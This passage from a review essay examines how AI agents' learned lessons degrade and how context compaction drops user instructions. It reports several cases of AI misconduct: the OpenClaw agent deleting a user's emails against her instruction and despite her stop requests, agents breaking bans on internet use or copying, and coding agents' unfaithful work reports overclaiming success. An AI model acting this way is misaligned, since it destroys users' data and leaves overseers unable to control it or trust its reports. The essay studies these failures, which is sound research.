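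Adding more lessons can lower an agent's success rate. The same model's success rate on those tasks fell from 49.7% with lessons from one past task to 44.4% with lessons from four. Jayaram and colleagues found that the best number depends on the model. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best on AppWorld with all 191 of its guidelines. The weaker gpt-oss-120b completed 51.2% of tasks with all 199 of its own guidelines and 55.4% with about 29 selected ones.

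### Unfamiliar tasks

Some lessons help with tasks that aren't near-copies of the original, which suggests they are more than stored answers. *RIMRULE* (2026) reports that short rules learned from failures raised accuracy on the "unseen" part of ToolHop, a test of tool use, from 35.1% to 43.1%, while worked examples raised it to 37.9%. *EvoSkill* reports that a skill about persisting with searches, learned on one question-answering benchmark, raised scores on another by 5.3 percentage points.

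Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on kinds of websites it had not learned from. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of correct steps rose from 35.0% to 38.1%, but the share of tasks with every step correct rose only from 1.4% to 1.7%. The lessons seem to have improved individual decisions without making the agent reliable.

Agents' skills work better when they are drawn from varied experience. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills drawn from the runs of several models led to 73.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills drawn from one model's runs. This fits the idea that a schema needs several different cases. However, moving a skill from one professional role to another lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

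A lesson can also do serious harm outside its original setting. In a simulated science task described in *STRATA* (2026), the Hermes agent had to find a living thing. It retrieved a stored procedure for a task that looked similar but had the opposite goal, and followed it exactly. It scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, while an agent without memory solved the task. *STRATA* argues that concrete procedures transfer well because an agent can execute them directly, and that they are dangerous for the same reason. Abstract lessons are safer but help less. Linking procedures with opposite goals, so that the agent sees a warning, raised the average score on this benchmark from 78.7 to as much as 96.7.

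The procedure in the Hermes case was presumably sound for its own task, but other lessons are too broad from the start. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) traces one such lesson to two failed tasks on a code-hosting site, where the requests didn't identify which project or group the user meant. A model turned the failures into a general rule about "exhaustive exploration", requiring the agent to look through groups, projects and file trees by hand whenever a search found nothing. On a later task, an agent with this rule went through a project's files one by one. The rule didn't mention that the original requests gave the agent nothing specific to look for.

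### Repeated rewriting

Systems that rewrite a single memory after every task can lose much of it in one update. Zhang, Hu and colleagues observed this on AppWorld in an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet. After 60 updates, its memory contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next update cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory. ACE prevents this by keeping separate entries. When the researchers had ACE rewrite its whole playbook, its gain on AppWorld fell from 12.5 points to 3.6.

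The damage can also build up slowly, even when the lessons come from correct answers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and had it write lessons from the correct solutions and update them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

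Choosing puzzles that a model has just solved exaggerates the drop, since the model might have failed some of them on a second attempt anyway. Repeating the experiment with 33 puzzles and ten runs gives a fairer comparison. GPT-5.4 solved 58.5% of them per attempt without memory, 55.1% after one round of lesson-writing and 38.5% after ten.

To find the cause, the researchers restricted what each update could do. On a related set of puzzles, accuracy was 43.2% when the model could rewrite old lessons and 64.0% when it could only add or delete them. It rose to 70.0% when the model could only add lessons and couldn't see the earlier ones, and to 76.6% when the agent kept the raw solutions. Most of the loss therefore came from revising lessons based on earlier, imperfect ones, but some occurred when the model first wrote a lesson.

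Stronger models peak higher but still decline. Four models had full control over their own memories and could delete entries. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still above its score without memory.

### How wrong lessons spread

Some lessons are wrong from the start because the agent misunderstood why it failed. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) gives the example of a lesson telling agents to stop troubleshooting and pass the problem on after three unsuccessful explanations, even when there were repairs left to try.

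Wang, Panaganti and Zhou describe how such a lesson could return after being deleted. An agent follows the lesson, and the record of that run includes its mistaken actions. When a model later extracts lessons from the record, it may write the same one again. The researchers call this error reproduction. They counted a lesson as suspect if agents that retrieved it did worse than agents that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with a suspect ancestor were more likely to be suspect themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish a cause, because difficult tasks might produce the same pattern.

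Keeping raw runs doesn't prevent errors from spreading either. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents tend to imitate the runs they retrieve, including the mistakes. When the researchers added errors to the initial memory of a driving agent, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs.

Good feedback limits the problem. Zhang, Hu and colleagues deliberately had the Reflector write harmful lessons while ACE learned to label terms in financial documents. ACE normally raised accuracy on this task from 70.7% to 78.3%. Accuracy was still 76.1% when every fifth update was harmful, and it fell below 70.7% only when every update was harmful, reaching 66.7%. But when ACE learned during the test without correct answers, it reached only 67.3% on the same task, even though no harmful lessons were added deliberately. On AppWorld, where the agent can see whether its code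 runs, ACE did nearly as well without correct answers as with them.

Another safeguard is to have other models check each lesson. In the system described in *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), two models each attempt a task twice. A third model compares the four runs and proposes lessons, and the system saves a lesson only if both models that attempted the task approve it. Comparing runs can make an overgeneralized rule easier to spot, because one run may contradict a rule drawn from another.

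### Discarding detail or adding an inference

Like a compaction summary, a lesson could help because it is shorter than the original record or because it states a conclusion that the record doesn't.

Brevity doesn't seem to be the main benefit, since a longer set of lessons can do better than a shorter one. Jayaram and colleagues first prompted their model for a small set of highly relevant rules. The twelve it wrote read well and raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate on AppWorld by 2.9 points, while the full set of 191 guidelines raised it by 9.5. The difference came largely from lessons that had occurred only once, which a summarizer is likely to treat as unimportant. Long inputs don't seem to explain the puzzle results either, since Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points.

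The clearest evidence for the inference comes from a small experiment by Wang, Panaganti and Zhou. They had GPT-5.5 write pairs of skills for AppWorld with the same intended scope, one with a correct rule and one with an incorrect rule. Another model completed 23% of 30 tasks without skills, 40% with the correct skills and 20% with the incorrect ones. Both versions left out the details of any particular run, but only the correct one helped. The skills did not come from the agent's own runs, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents write correct lessons.

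Agents often write bad skills. *SkillsBench* (2026) had agents write skills and then gave these to a fresh session of the agent. Scores were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, whereas skills curated by people raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Evidence from an actual attempt seems to help. In *DENSE* (2026), advice based on an analysis of previous runs was more useful than general advice based on the task alone. With one model, an organized account of an earlier attempt led to scores 7.49 points higher than the raw history with a checker's verdict attached. On one task, the agent with the raw history kept testing settings and never produced the required file, while the agent with the organized account wrote the file and checked it.

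Leaving out detail does help somewhat. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) points out that a raw trajectory gives an agent outdated facts along with a useful procedure, and finds that raw trajectories help less as they get longer or as the new task differs more from the old one. But an agent can avoid this problem by leaving the trajectory out of its context, without deleting the file.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested a system that takes this approach, which they call Anti-Persistence. It stores past runs but no lessons. When a new task arrives, it retrieves up to five similar runs and either shows them to the agent directly or has a model write advice for that task. It then discards the advice and keeps the new run. Across the nine combinations in the table, this system completed 59.9% of tasks, compared with 53.5% for past runs alone and 49.0% for stored lessons. In a separate comparison, saving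 the advice for reuse lowered success in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28 points.

The advice replaced the past runs in the agent's context, so its advantage could come from the inference, the shorter text or both. An experiment could settle this by comparing agents given the full runs, a correct lesson, or both, but nobody seems to have done it. An agent that had both runs and stored lessons completed only 49.3% of tasks, but this may reflect the quality of the lessons.

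The evidence so far suggests that the main gain comes from adding a correct inference, and a smaller gain comes from keeping irrelevant text out of the context. This fits the useful-process claim, since the process that produces good general rules also produces overly general ones. It doesn't support the useful-error claim, because incorrect rules lowered performance.

It is also a weaker defence of compaction than it first appears, because a lesson-writer usually has a finished run and some sign of whether it worked, while a summarizer partway through a task often doesn't know which of the agent's choices will turn out to be mistakes.

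The gain also doesn't require deleting the original trajectories. ReasoningBank keeps each trajectory beside its lessons, and Anti-Persistence keeps only the trajectories. In the music example, the saved run would show that the agent had set the page size itself, which someone would need to know to correct the rule.

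## Instructions and commitments lost in compaction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" at Meta (Fortune, 2026), asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to". In posts that Willison (2026) quotes, she says the agent began deleting her email anyway, and that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

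The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue says her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. A screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete messages while she tells it to stop. It doesn't show the summary the agent was working from, so the compaction explanation rests on her account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes that explanation to her.

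Compaction can't fully explain the agent's behavior. According to Yue, compaction had already happened when she told the agent to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m., and the agent carried on. The software may not have passed her messages to the model while commands were running.

### Remembering to do something later

Psychologists call the ability that failed here prospective memory, which means remembering to do, or not do, something when the occasion arises. The occasion is an event in an event-based task, such as seeing the friend you have a message for, and a time in a time-based task, such as taking a pill at eight o'clock. A typical experiment gives people another task, such as rating words, and asks them to press a key whenever a certain word appears. Event-based tasks tend to be easier because the event can act as a cue, while time-based tasks require people to remember to check the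 clock.

In Schacter's example of the baby in the hot car, the parent still intends to drop the child off but has no cue to remember. Anything that reminded the parent of the child would also bring back the intention, which is why safety campaigns advise drivers to leave a bag or phone on the back seat.

Yue's instruction was an event-based task. The agent had to remember it when it was about to delete something, but no external cue marked that moment. If her explanation is right, the agent was also worse off than the parent, because its context no longer contained the instruction and no cue could have brought it back.

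Time-based tasks may be easier to protect. A language model has no clock, so an agent can act at five o'clock only if another program gives it the time or starts it up. That program can keep the scheduled time through any number of compactions. In the museum example, the curator's request for a list of overdue loans has no such protection, because the agent has to notice that the merge is complete and know that this is the cue to produce the list.

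### Recreating the inbox incident

Wang and colleagues modelled their email experiment on Yue's report. Their agent used the open model gpt-oss-120b and had tools for listing, reading and deleting messages. Its inbox held 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. The software compacted the history once, at 100,000 tokens, using OpenClaw's summarizing prompt. A scripted user then told the agent to continue, with phrases such as "Keep going", but didn't approve any deletions. The researchers made 20 summaries this way and continued from each five times, using a different phrase each time.

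The agent deleted no emails before compaction. Afterward, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The number was 13 when the scripted user restated the instruction. In one of those 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

Only 25 of the 100 sessions used a summary that kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). The difference is large, but it comes from only 20 summaries, five that kept the instruction and 15 that lost it.

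OpenClaw's prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences, under which the summarizer is supposed to list any the user has mentioned. The user's instruction was still missing from 15 of the 20 summaries.

### How many instructions survive

The same researchers then tested a wider range of side constraints, which are standing instructions that affect how a task is done but not its goal. They wrote 15, such as always searching the web before answering, never writing the user's phone number in a file, and giving measurements in metric units. They added one at a time to the first user message of a long history, had a summarizer compact the history, and asked GPT-5.4 whether the instruction was still in the result. A person who checked 50 of these judgments agreed with all of them.

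The histories came from tool-using agents, web research and ordinary chats. They were about 100,000 tokens long for most methods and 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini. These are the shares of instructions that survived for some of the methods:

| Method | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
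| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The reported average of 17% matches the plain mean of all eight methods across the three kinds of history. Two of the eight don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. Without them, the average would be about 23%.

The chat histories are an extreme case because each joins about 128 separate conversations. An instruction from the first conversation can look irrelevant by the end, and a careful human summarizer might leave it out too.

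Summarizers kept many more instructions from shorter histories, up to about 90% when a tool-use history was 10,000 tokens. They also kept more of the instructions that came later. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of instructions from the start of a tool-use history, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. Putting "This is an important constraint" in front of an instruction raised the share kept from 24% to 38%. Repeating the instruction also helped, but the gains levelled off.

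The summarizer seems more likely to have overlooked these instructions, or treated them as unimportant for continuing the task, than to have run out of space for them. The summaries by gpt-oss-120b ran to several hundred tokens, and one of these instructions takes up perhaps 15.

### Losses over repeated compactions

Each compaction in a long run is another chance to lose an instruction. In the program-rebuilding runs by Salle and colleagues, the three rules against cheating, which included bans on using the internet and copying the original program, kept disappearing after the tenth compaction. The average number missing rose from 0.92 in the first summary to 2.65 in the thirtieth. Here too, the summaries left out something the prompt had requested, because it asked for constraints that should persist.

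The models differed enormously:

| Model | Average number of rules missing | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

Part of the rise over time, from 0.92 to 2.65, may reflect which models were still compacting. Claude Opus 4.6 compacted only about five times per run even at the lowest threshold, so most of the tenth and later summaries probably came from the two GPT models, which dropped more rules from the start. The rest of the rise presumably occurs because each summary builds on the last and nothing restores a dropped rule.

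For *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) took 20 sets of instructions for coding agents from public software projects and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compress them with the compaction prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The share of safety rules that survived fell from 53% after one round of compression to 10% after five.

These figures are weaker evidence about ordinary compaction than they seem, because the instructions themselves were the text being compressed, and each round was supposed to halve it. If every round met that target, only about 3% of the text was left after five, so rules survived better than the text as a whole. The researchers also cut off any output over the limit before scoring it, which could remove rules the model had kept. Their figures for a single round are also inconsistent. The main results show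 four models keeping 45% to 53% of the rules at half length, but the discussion of limitations gives a range of 19% to 42%. In practice, software can also reload an instruction file from disk instead of summarizing it.

### Why one study finds 17% and another 81%

Far more instructions seem to survive in real coding sessions. Salle and colleagues took 44 Claude Code sessions that included at least one compaction, and had a model list the constraints users had stated before compaction. Of the 269 constraints, 81% were still present in the next summary. A second, stricter model judge put the figure at about 75%.

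Much of the gap comes from the two studies counting different kinds of constraints. More than a third of the constraints in the coding sessions were feature requirements, which specify what to build, and the summaries lost only 6.2% of those. They lost 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. Process instructions and scope exclusions are closest to the side constraints that Wang and colleagues tested, and about 64% of the two kinds combined survived.

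The choice of summarizer probably explains much of the rest of the gap between the two studies. Wang and colleagues used mainly fairly small open models. In the program-rebuilding runs, where every model had the same prompt and rules, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83% of the rules on average, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex kept 9%. Some of that difference may come from how often each model compacted, but it is as large as the whole gap between the studies.

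An instruction's position also matters. Wang and colleagues put most of their instructions at the beginning, where summarizers are most likely to miss them, whereas users in a real session give instructions throughout.

The use of artificial instructions explains only a little of the loss. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in reports of software problems, using histories of agents working on those problems, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

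For a strong model in an ordinary coding session, a loss of about a third of process instructions and exclusions is probably a better estimate than 17% or 81%, neither of which is a general rate. That estimate comes from a small sample, which included only 39 process instructions.

### Instructions that fade without compaction

Agents also disregard instructions that are still in their context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 12 models through a scripted software investigation with no compaction. In the second turn, the model read a file containing eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the scripted user asked for a detailed report, and software checked the report against the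 rules.

At turn 5, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of runs. This fell to 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, although the model included the incident number every time.

Gamage's main explanation is that the model attends less to the rules as more text accumulates after them. Gamage also acknowledges that the model may be imitating its own earlier responses. Those responses would cue the model to follow requirements but not prohibitions, because a response that includes the incident number gives the model an example to copy, while a response without bullet points contains no trace of the rule against them.

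The evidence doesn't support a general rule that prohibitions fade and requirements last. Gamage recorded results for individual rules in only four models. Most of the decline came from the ban on bullet points, which are a natural choice for a report. Mistral Large 3 also increasingly broke a ban on code blocks, but all four models obeyed the other three prohibitions at least 87% of the time. Gemma 4 broke almost no rules, while Qwen 3.5 often left out the phrase it was required to end each response with. None of the rules concerned anything with serious consequences.

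Wang and colleagues measured the effect of distance and compaction together. In one test, gpt-oss-120b had to choose between an action that complied with an instruction and one that didn't. The history came from a tool-using agent, and the compliant choice was the right one in every case:

| What the model received | Compliant choices |
|---|---|
| Full history without the instruction | 46% |
| Full history with the instruction at the start | 65% |
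| Summary of that history, using Anthropic's prompt | 59% |
| Summary with the instruction added at the end | 98% |

The instruction lacked most of its potential effect even with the full history. Two smaller models hardly responded to it with the full history, and both made more compliant choices after compaction. The shorter context may have helped, or the summary may have changed their choices for some unrelated reason.

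Compaction reduced compliance much more when gpt-oss-120b could respond freely and use tools, which is closer to how an agent works. On a set of six instructions, the model complied 73% of the time with the full history and 32% with the summary. It complied 28% of the time without the instruction, so compaction had removed almost all of the instruction's effect.

### Whether agents break the rules they lose

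Losing a rule does harm only if the agent then does something the rule would have prevented. To check whether this happened, Salle and colleagues found the point in each run where an agent first cheated. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs on the two main tasks. In 10 of those runs, it did so before the first compaction, while the full instructions were still in its context, so compaction can't have caused those violations.

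The GPT models behaved differently. In the 21 runs where one of them broke a rule, the first violation came before the first compaction in only one run, and in 15 it came after a summary that had dropped that rule. But these models' summaries dropped most rules most of the time, so one would expect roughly this result even if losing the rule had no effect.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers looked at agents' behavior between one compaction and the next, excluding runs where the agent had cheated before its first compaction. Agents broke a rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) when the summary had dropped it, compared with 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) when the summary had kept it. All 26 violations were of the ban on using the internet. In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of 24 dropped constraints that later became relevant (29%), compared with 26 of 137 that the summary had kept (19%).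 Violations were more common after a rule was dropped in both comparisons, as expected, but either difference could easily be due to chance.

The difference was much larger in the inbox experiment, at 37% against 8%. One likely reason is that deleting emails is the obvious next step for an agent that has been sorting them, and only the instruction prevented it. An agent rebuilding a program can usually continue without the internet, so it has less reason to break the rule. In the coding sessions, half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again, so the agent had no occasion to break them.

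Ordinary benchmark scores don't reflect these violations. When Salle and colleagues gave a score of zero to every run that broke a rule, scores were 0.03 below the task average in runs with no compaction and 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more compactions. Without this penalty, scores stayed roughly flat. But agents also have more opportunities to cheat in longer runs, so compaction didn't necessarily cause the drop.

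### Keeping instructions outside the summary

Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. For the simpler one, they added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the summarizer to preserve every instruction that should govern later responses. On the chat histories, this raised the share of instructions that survived from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another open model.

The other remedy, a separate extractor, worked much better. After each user message, a small 9-billion-parameter model checks whether the message contains an instruction meant to last. If it does, the model adds a one-sentence version to a list, unless the list already has it. The software keeps the list outside the conversation and attaches it to the end of every summary. This preserved 90.3% of instructions in the chat histories, 93.7% in the tool-use histories and 95.1% in the research histories.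 Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Even with hundreds of user messages, extraction took no more than about 13 seconds in total.

Extracting instructions is easier than summarizing because the extractor reads each message as it arrives and doesn't have to find a single sentence among 100,000 tokens. Attaching the list to the end of the summary also puts the instructions where a model is most likely to follow them.

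Losing instructions of this kind is mainly a defect. A few extra lines in the summary prevent most of the loss, and the summary can still leave out everything else.

An extractor can still miss rules that don't look like instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues wrote 50 safety rules in four grammatical forms and asked GPT-5.4-mini to identify them. It identified all of the rules phrased as commands but only 62% of those phrased as statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". When they asked instead whether removing a sentence could make some action unsafe, it identified 90% of the statements but made a few more mistakes on the other forms. The curator's remark about the dates in the oldest spreadsheet is similar. It wasn't an instruction, but the agent will corrupt the catalogue if it forgets the remark.

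Zerhoudi and colleagues use this question in a system that copies rules word for word and compresses the rest. If the rules alone don't fit in the space, the system reports a failure instead of dropping some of them. In a test with 200 medical scenarios, it preserved 95.5% of the safety rules and led to the right decision 97% of the time. Ordinary summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6 preserved 81% and led to the right decision 92.5% of the time. But cutting off the end of the text did about as well as the new system, which suggests that many of the rules came early and that the test was not very demanding.

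Users can also withdraw instructions. The procedure that Wang and colleagues describe adds new instructions and skips repeated ones, but has no explicit step for removing withdrawn ones. If the curator later told the agent to delete the duplicates, the list might contain both the old and new instructions, and the agent would have to work out which still applied.

### Promises

An agent can also commit itself to something nobody asked for. Suppose the curator had not asked for the list of overdue loans, but the agent had offered to send it after the merge. She would have the same reason to expect the list, but she would not have mentioned it in any of her messages.

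The experiments on lost instructions don't cover such promises. Wang and colleagues told their extractor to take instructions only from the user's messages, so it would save the curator's request but not the agent's offer. Salle and colleagues told their model to ignore any constraint that only the agent had stated. Anthropic has two default summarizing prompts, and only the one for developers' own software mentions promises to the user.

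The distinction matters less when an agent accepts an instruction, because a reply such as "I'll ask before I delete anything" repeats what the user said. But the reply also gives the user a reason to stop watching the agent. After compaction, the curator can still see the reply on her screen, but the agent's context may contain neither her instruction nor its answer.

After the inbox incident, according to The Daily Star, the agent told Yue, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This doesn't show that the agent still had her instruction in its context when it was deleting her email, since a model may say it remembers something the user has just mentioned. The agent also promised it would not happen again and said it had saved the rule to its memory. Saving the rule, if it did so, was more useful than the promise, because the next compaction could remove a promise that existed only in the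 conversation.

An experiment on promises could borrow the design of prospective-memory research. In some runs the user would ask for the list of loans, and in others the agent would offer it in the same words. After compaction, the agent would finish the merge, and the researchers would record whether it sent the list. They could also vary the cue, such as by having the database display a message about loans when the merge is complete. If the message helped, the commitment was still in the agent's context and only needed a prompt. If the agent ignored the message, or responded to it just as often in runs where nobody had mentioned a list, compaction had probably removed the commitment.

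## What a compacted agent believes about itself and its work

Compaction can remove an agent's record of its own work as well as its user's instructions. How much losing the record matters depends on whether self-knowledge requires one. People can have some self-knowledge without such a record, since some patients with severe amnesia can accurately describe their own personalities without recalling any relevant events.

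### Knowing one's traits without remembering events

Psychologists have two main accounts of how people judge whether they have a trait such as kindness. In one, people recall times when they acted kindly or unkindly and work out the answer. In the other, they remember a conclusion they reached long ago. People with normal memories can do either, which makes the accounts hard to tell apart, but someone with amnesia for events can only do the second.

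*Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom, 1996) describes W.J., an 18-year-old student who injured her head in a fall and lost her memory of the previous six or seven months, including her whole time at college. Five days after the fall, the researchers asked her for a memory from the past six months to go with each of 24 words, such as "car" and "lonely". She couldn't recall any, while students with normal memories answered 96% of the time. She also rated how well 80 adjectives described her at college, and did so again four weeks later, when her memories had returned.

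Her two sets of college ratings correlated at r = 0.74, about as well as those of students who had never lost their memories. Her high-school ratings matched her later college ratings less closely (r = 0.53). This is modest evidence that she knew what she had been like at college and wasn't describing herself as she was in high school, which she remembered better. The difference between the correlations is significant only on a one-tailed test.

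Two patients with greater losses, K.C. and D.B., did about as well. Neither could recall any event from his life or imagine his own future. Tulving tested K.C., and Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides (2002) tested D.B. in *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self*. The figures in brackets are for people with normal memories.

| Patient | Agreement between two sets of self-ratings | Agreement with someone close |
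|---|---|---|
| W.J. | r = 0.74 (0.78) | Boyfriend, r = 0.65 (0.65) |
| K.C. | 78% of traits | Mother, 73% of traits |
| D.B. | r = 0.69 (0.74) | Daughter, r = 0.64 (0.62) |

Some of this agreement arises because people tend to describe one another in similar terms. D.B.'s self-ratings correlated at 0.30 even with the ratings that other people's children gave their own parents. Still, his knowledge of his traits had survived better than the rest of his memory. He answered only 42% of questions about the facts of his life, while the comparison group answered 92%, and his ratings of his daughter's personality agreed poorly with her own.

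A self-description can also go out of date. In *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation*, Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues (2016) point out that K.C.'s accident had changed his personality, and that his self-ratings matched his mother's view of him after the accident rather than before it. He had updated his self-description without being able to recall the events that changed him. K.R., a patient with Alzheimer's disease, still described herself as she had been before her illness. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* attributes the difference to semantic memory, which K.C. had kept and K.R. was losing.

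Juskenaite and colleagues suggest that patients might instead imagine a situation, notice how they would be inclined to act, and infer the trait from that. This would require no stored self-description. A good test would be to study a patient whose personality had changed too recently for them to have learned about it, but the researchers knew of no such study.

Losing memories of events may still be harmful. *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient, S.G., who was less certain of his traits after losing memories of his past. Memories of events also keep a self-description from becoming too broad. When people with normal memories think of themselves as independent, they tend to recall an exception, such as the time they asked a friend to explain a new video camera.

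### Flattering memories and their cost

Most people's self-knowledge is also biased in their favor. According to Juskenaite and colleagues, mentally healthy people tend to remember more good things about themselves than bad and to rate themselves above average on desirable qualities, while others see them less favorably than they see themselves. The researchers cite reviews that link this bias to reaching goals and to mental and physical well-being.

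Schacter makes a similar case for optimism about the future, which earlier research had linked to productivity, friendship and coping with stress. Memory may help sustain this optimism. In one of his experiments, people forgot the details of unpleasant imagined events faster than those of pleasant or neutral ones.

These findings are some of the clearer evidence that memory errors can be useful, but many are only associations. People whose lives are going well may have more good things to remember.

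The drawback is poor calibration, meaning that people's expectations don't match what happens. For example, they underestimate how long a task will take because they misremember how long the last one took.

A flattering summary has no obvious benefit for an agent. No study has shown that an agent has a mood to protect or that it works better when it overrates itself. The closest equivalent to motivation is persistence, and an agent can easily persist too long if, as Lindenbauer and colleagues suspected, summaries hide signs of failure.

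### Three kinds of self-knowledge in an agent

An agent's self-knowledge is stored in several places, and compaction affects them differently:

| Kind | Example | Where it is | What compaction can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing dispositions | A habit of writing long explanations | The weights | Nothing to the disposition itself, though a new context may change how the agent acts |
| Knowledge of abilities and past errors | "My edits to this file keep breaking the layout" | Partly the weights, partly the context or saved notes | Lose or distort whatever the agent learned during the run |
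| The record of this run | "I have checked 20 of the 61 pairs" | The context, with some traces in files | Lose it, or change how much the agent seems to have done |

A compacted agent is in much the same position as K.C. when it describes its dispositions. Compaction doesn't change the weights that produce its habits, so it can describe those habits as well as it could before. The description may be no more accurate than K.R.'s, for instance if the model learned it from text about an earlier model.

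The record of a run is the most exposed to compaction, but some of it survives in the agent's files. *CompAct-Bench* tested how much this helps by having coding agents resume a task three-quarters of the way through, with the files as they stood but no history or summary. They solved 71.9% of the tasks, compared with 15.6% when they had to start again from the original files. With both the current files and a summary, they solved 86.1%.

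Web research leaves much less behind than coding does. Agents solved 52.9% of research tasks on average when compaction came a quarter of the way through, but only 34.6% when it came three-quarters of the way through. On coding tasks, the rate rose from 64.0% to 86.1% over the same change in timing.

Semenov and Dorofeev rely on this difference in a system that deletes old material without summarizing it. The system removes records of actions before records of exploration, because an agent can inspect the results of its actions. But inspection won't reveal a failed attempt that the agent undid, or that the agent never made a particular check.

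### Reports that claim too much

Agents often overstate their work even when they still have the full record. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or unsupported by the record.

A separate analysis covered 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. About 69% overstated success. Only 13 claims misdescribed an action, for example by reporting one the agent had not taken, and 21 misreported the result of a check. More often, the agent had done the work, but it did not achieve what the agent claimed. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and assured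 the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next try. Because this sample includes only errors that users noticed, it may understate how often agents claim to have run tests that they never ran.

The study measured overclaiming but did not compare sessions with and without compaction. Compaction could make overclaims harder to correct, though. The researchers' detector caught 87% of the unsupported claims by comparing each report with the earlier record, which a compacted agent no longer has in its context. A summarizer might also copy "Done" from the history into the summary as a fact.

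### Overstated progress after compaction

*CompAct-Bench* comes closer to isolating compaction, because each agent resumed from the same point with the same files and number of remaining actions, and only the summary varied. For the runs that failed, a model compared each summary with the history it replaced. The summary presented something tentative as settled in 57% of the runs where the agent stopped early, and in 46% of those where it ran out of actions. The museum summary contained the same error, since it described suspected duplicates as duplicates. In one real case, all twelve summaries kept the crucial fact, but whether the agent succeeded quickly or ran out of actions depended on how certain the summary made that fact sound.

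However, agents can also jump to conclusions without a misleading summary. They treated an unconfirmed idea as established in 46% of the failed runs where this could be judged, and the rate was only about five percentage points higher when the summary had overstated something.

Agents also forgot progress more often than they imagined it. They repeated finished work in 55% of the failed runs that the model could judge on this point, and skipped unfinished work or claimed to have done it in 10%.

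Min and Chen also found few clear cases of overstated progress. Of the 29 failures they traced to a summary entry, at most six involved a partial result that the summary presented as complete. In five others, the summary contained an instruction to report a result that nobody had asked for, and the agent submitted that result as its answer.

### Repeated work and failed attempts

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a task can fail after compaction without compaction being the cause. To isolate the effect, researchers need to run the same agent on the same tasks with its full history. Min and Chen did this on AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Luna:

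| What the agent kept | Tasks solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 84.1% | 12.1 |
| A summary and the latest step | 76.8% | 18.6 |
| Recent history only | 53.2% | 30.0 |

The extra steps probably include a good deal of repeated work. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes losing important information after compaction, and having to obtain it again, as a common experience in coding. But Min and Chen did not classify the extra steps, and their test favored the full history, which reached only about 12,500 tokens and so probably caused little context rot.

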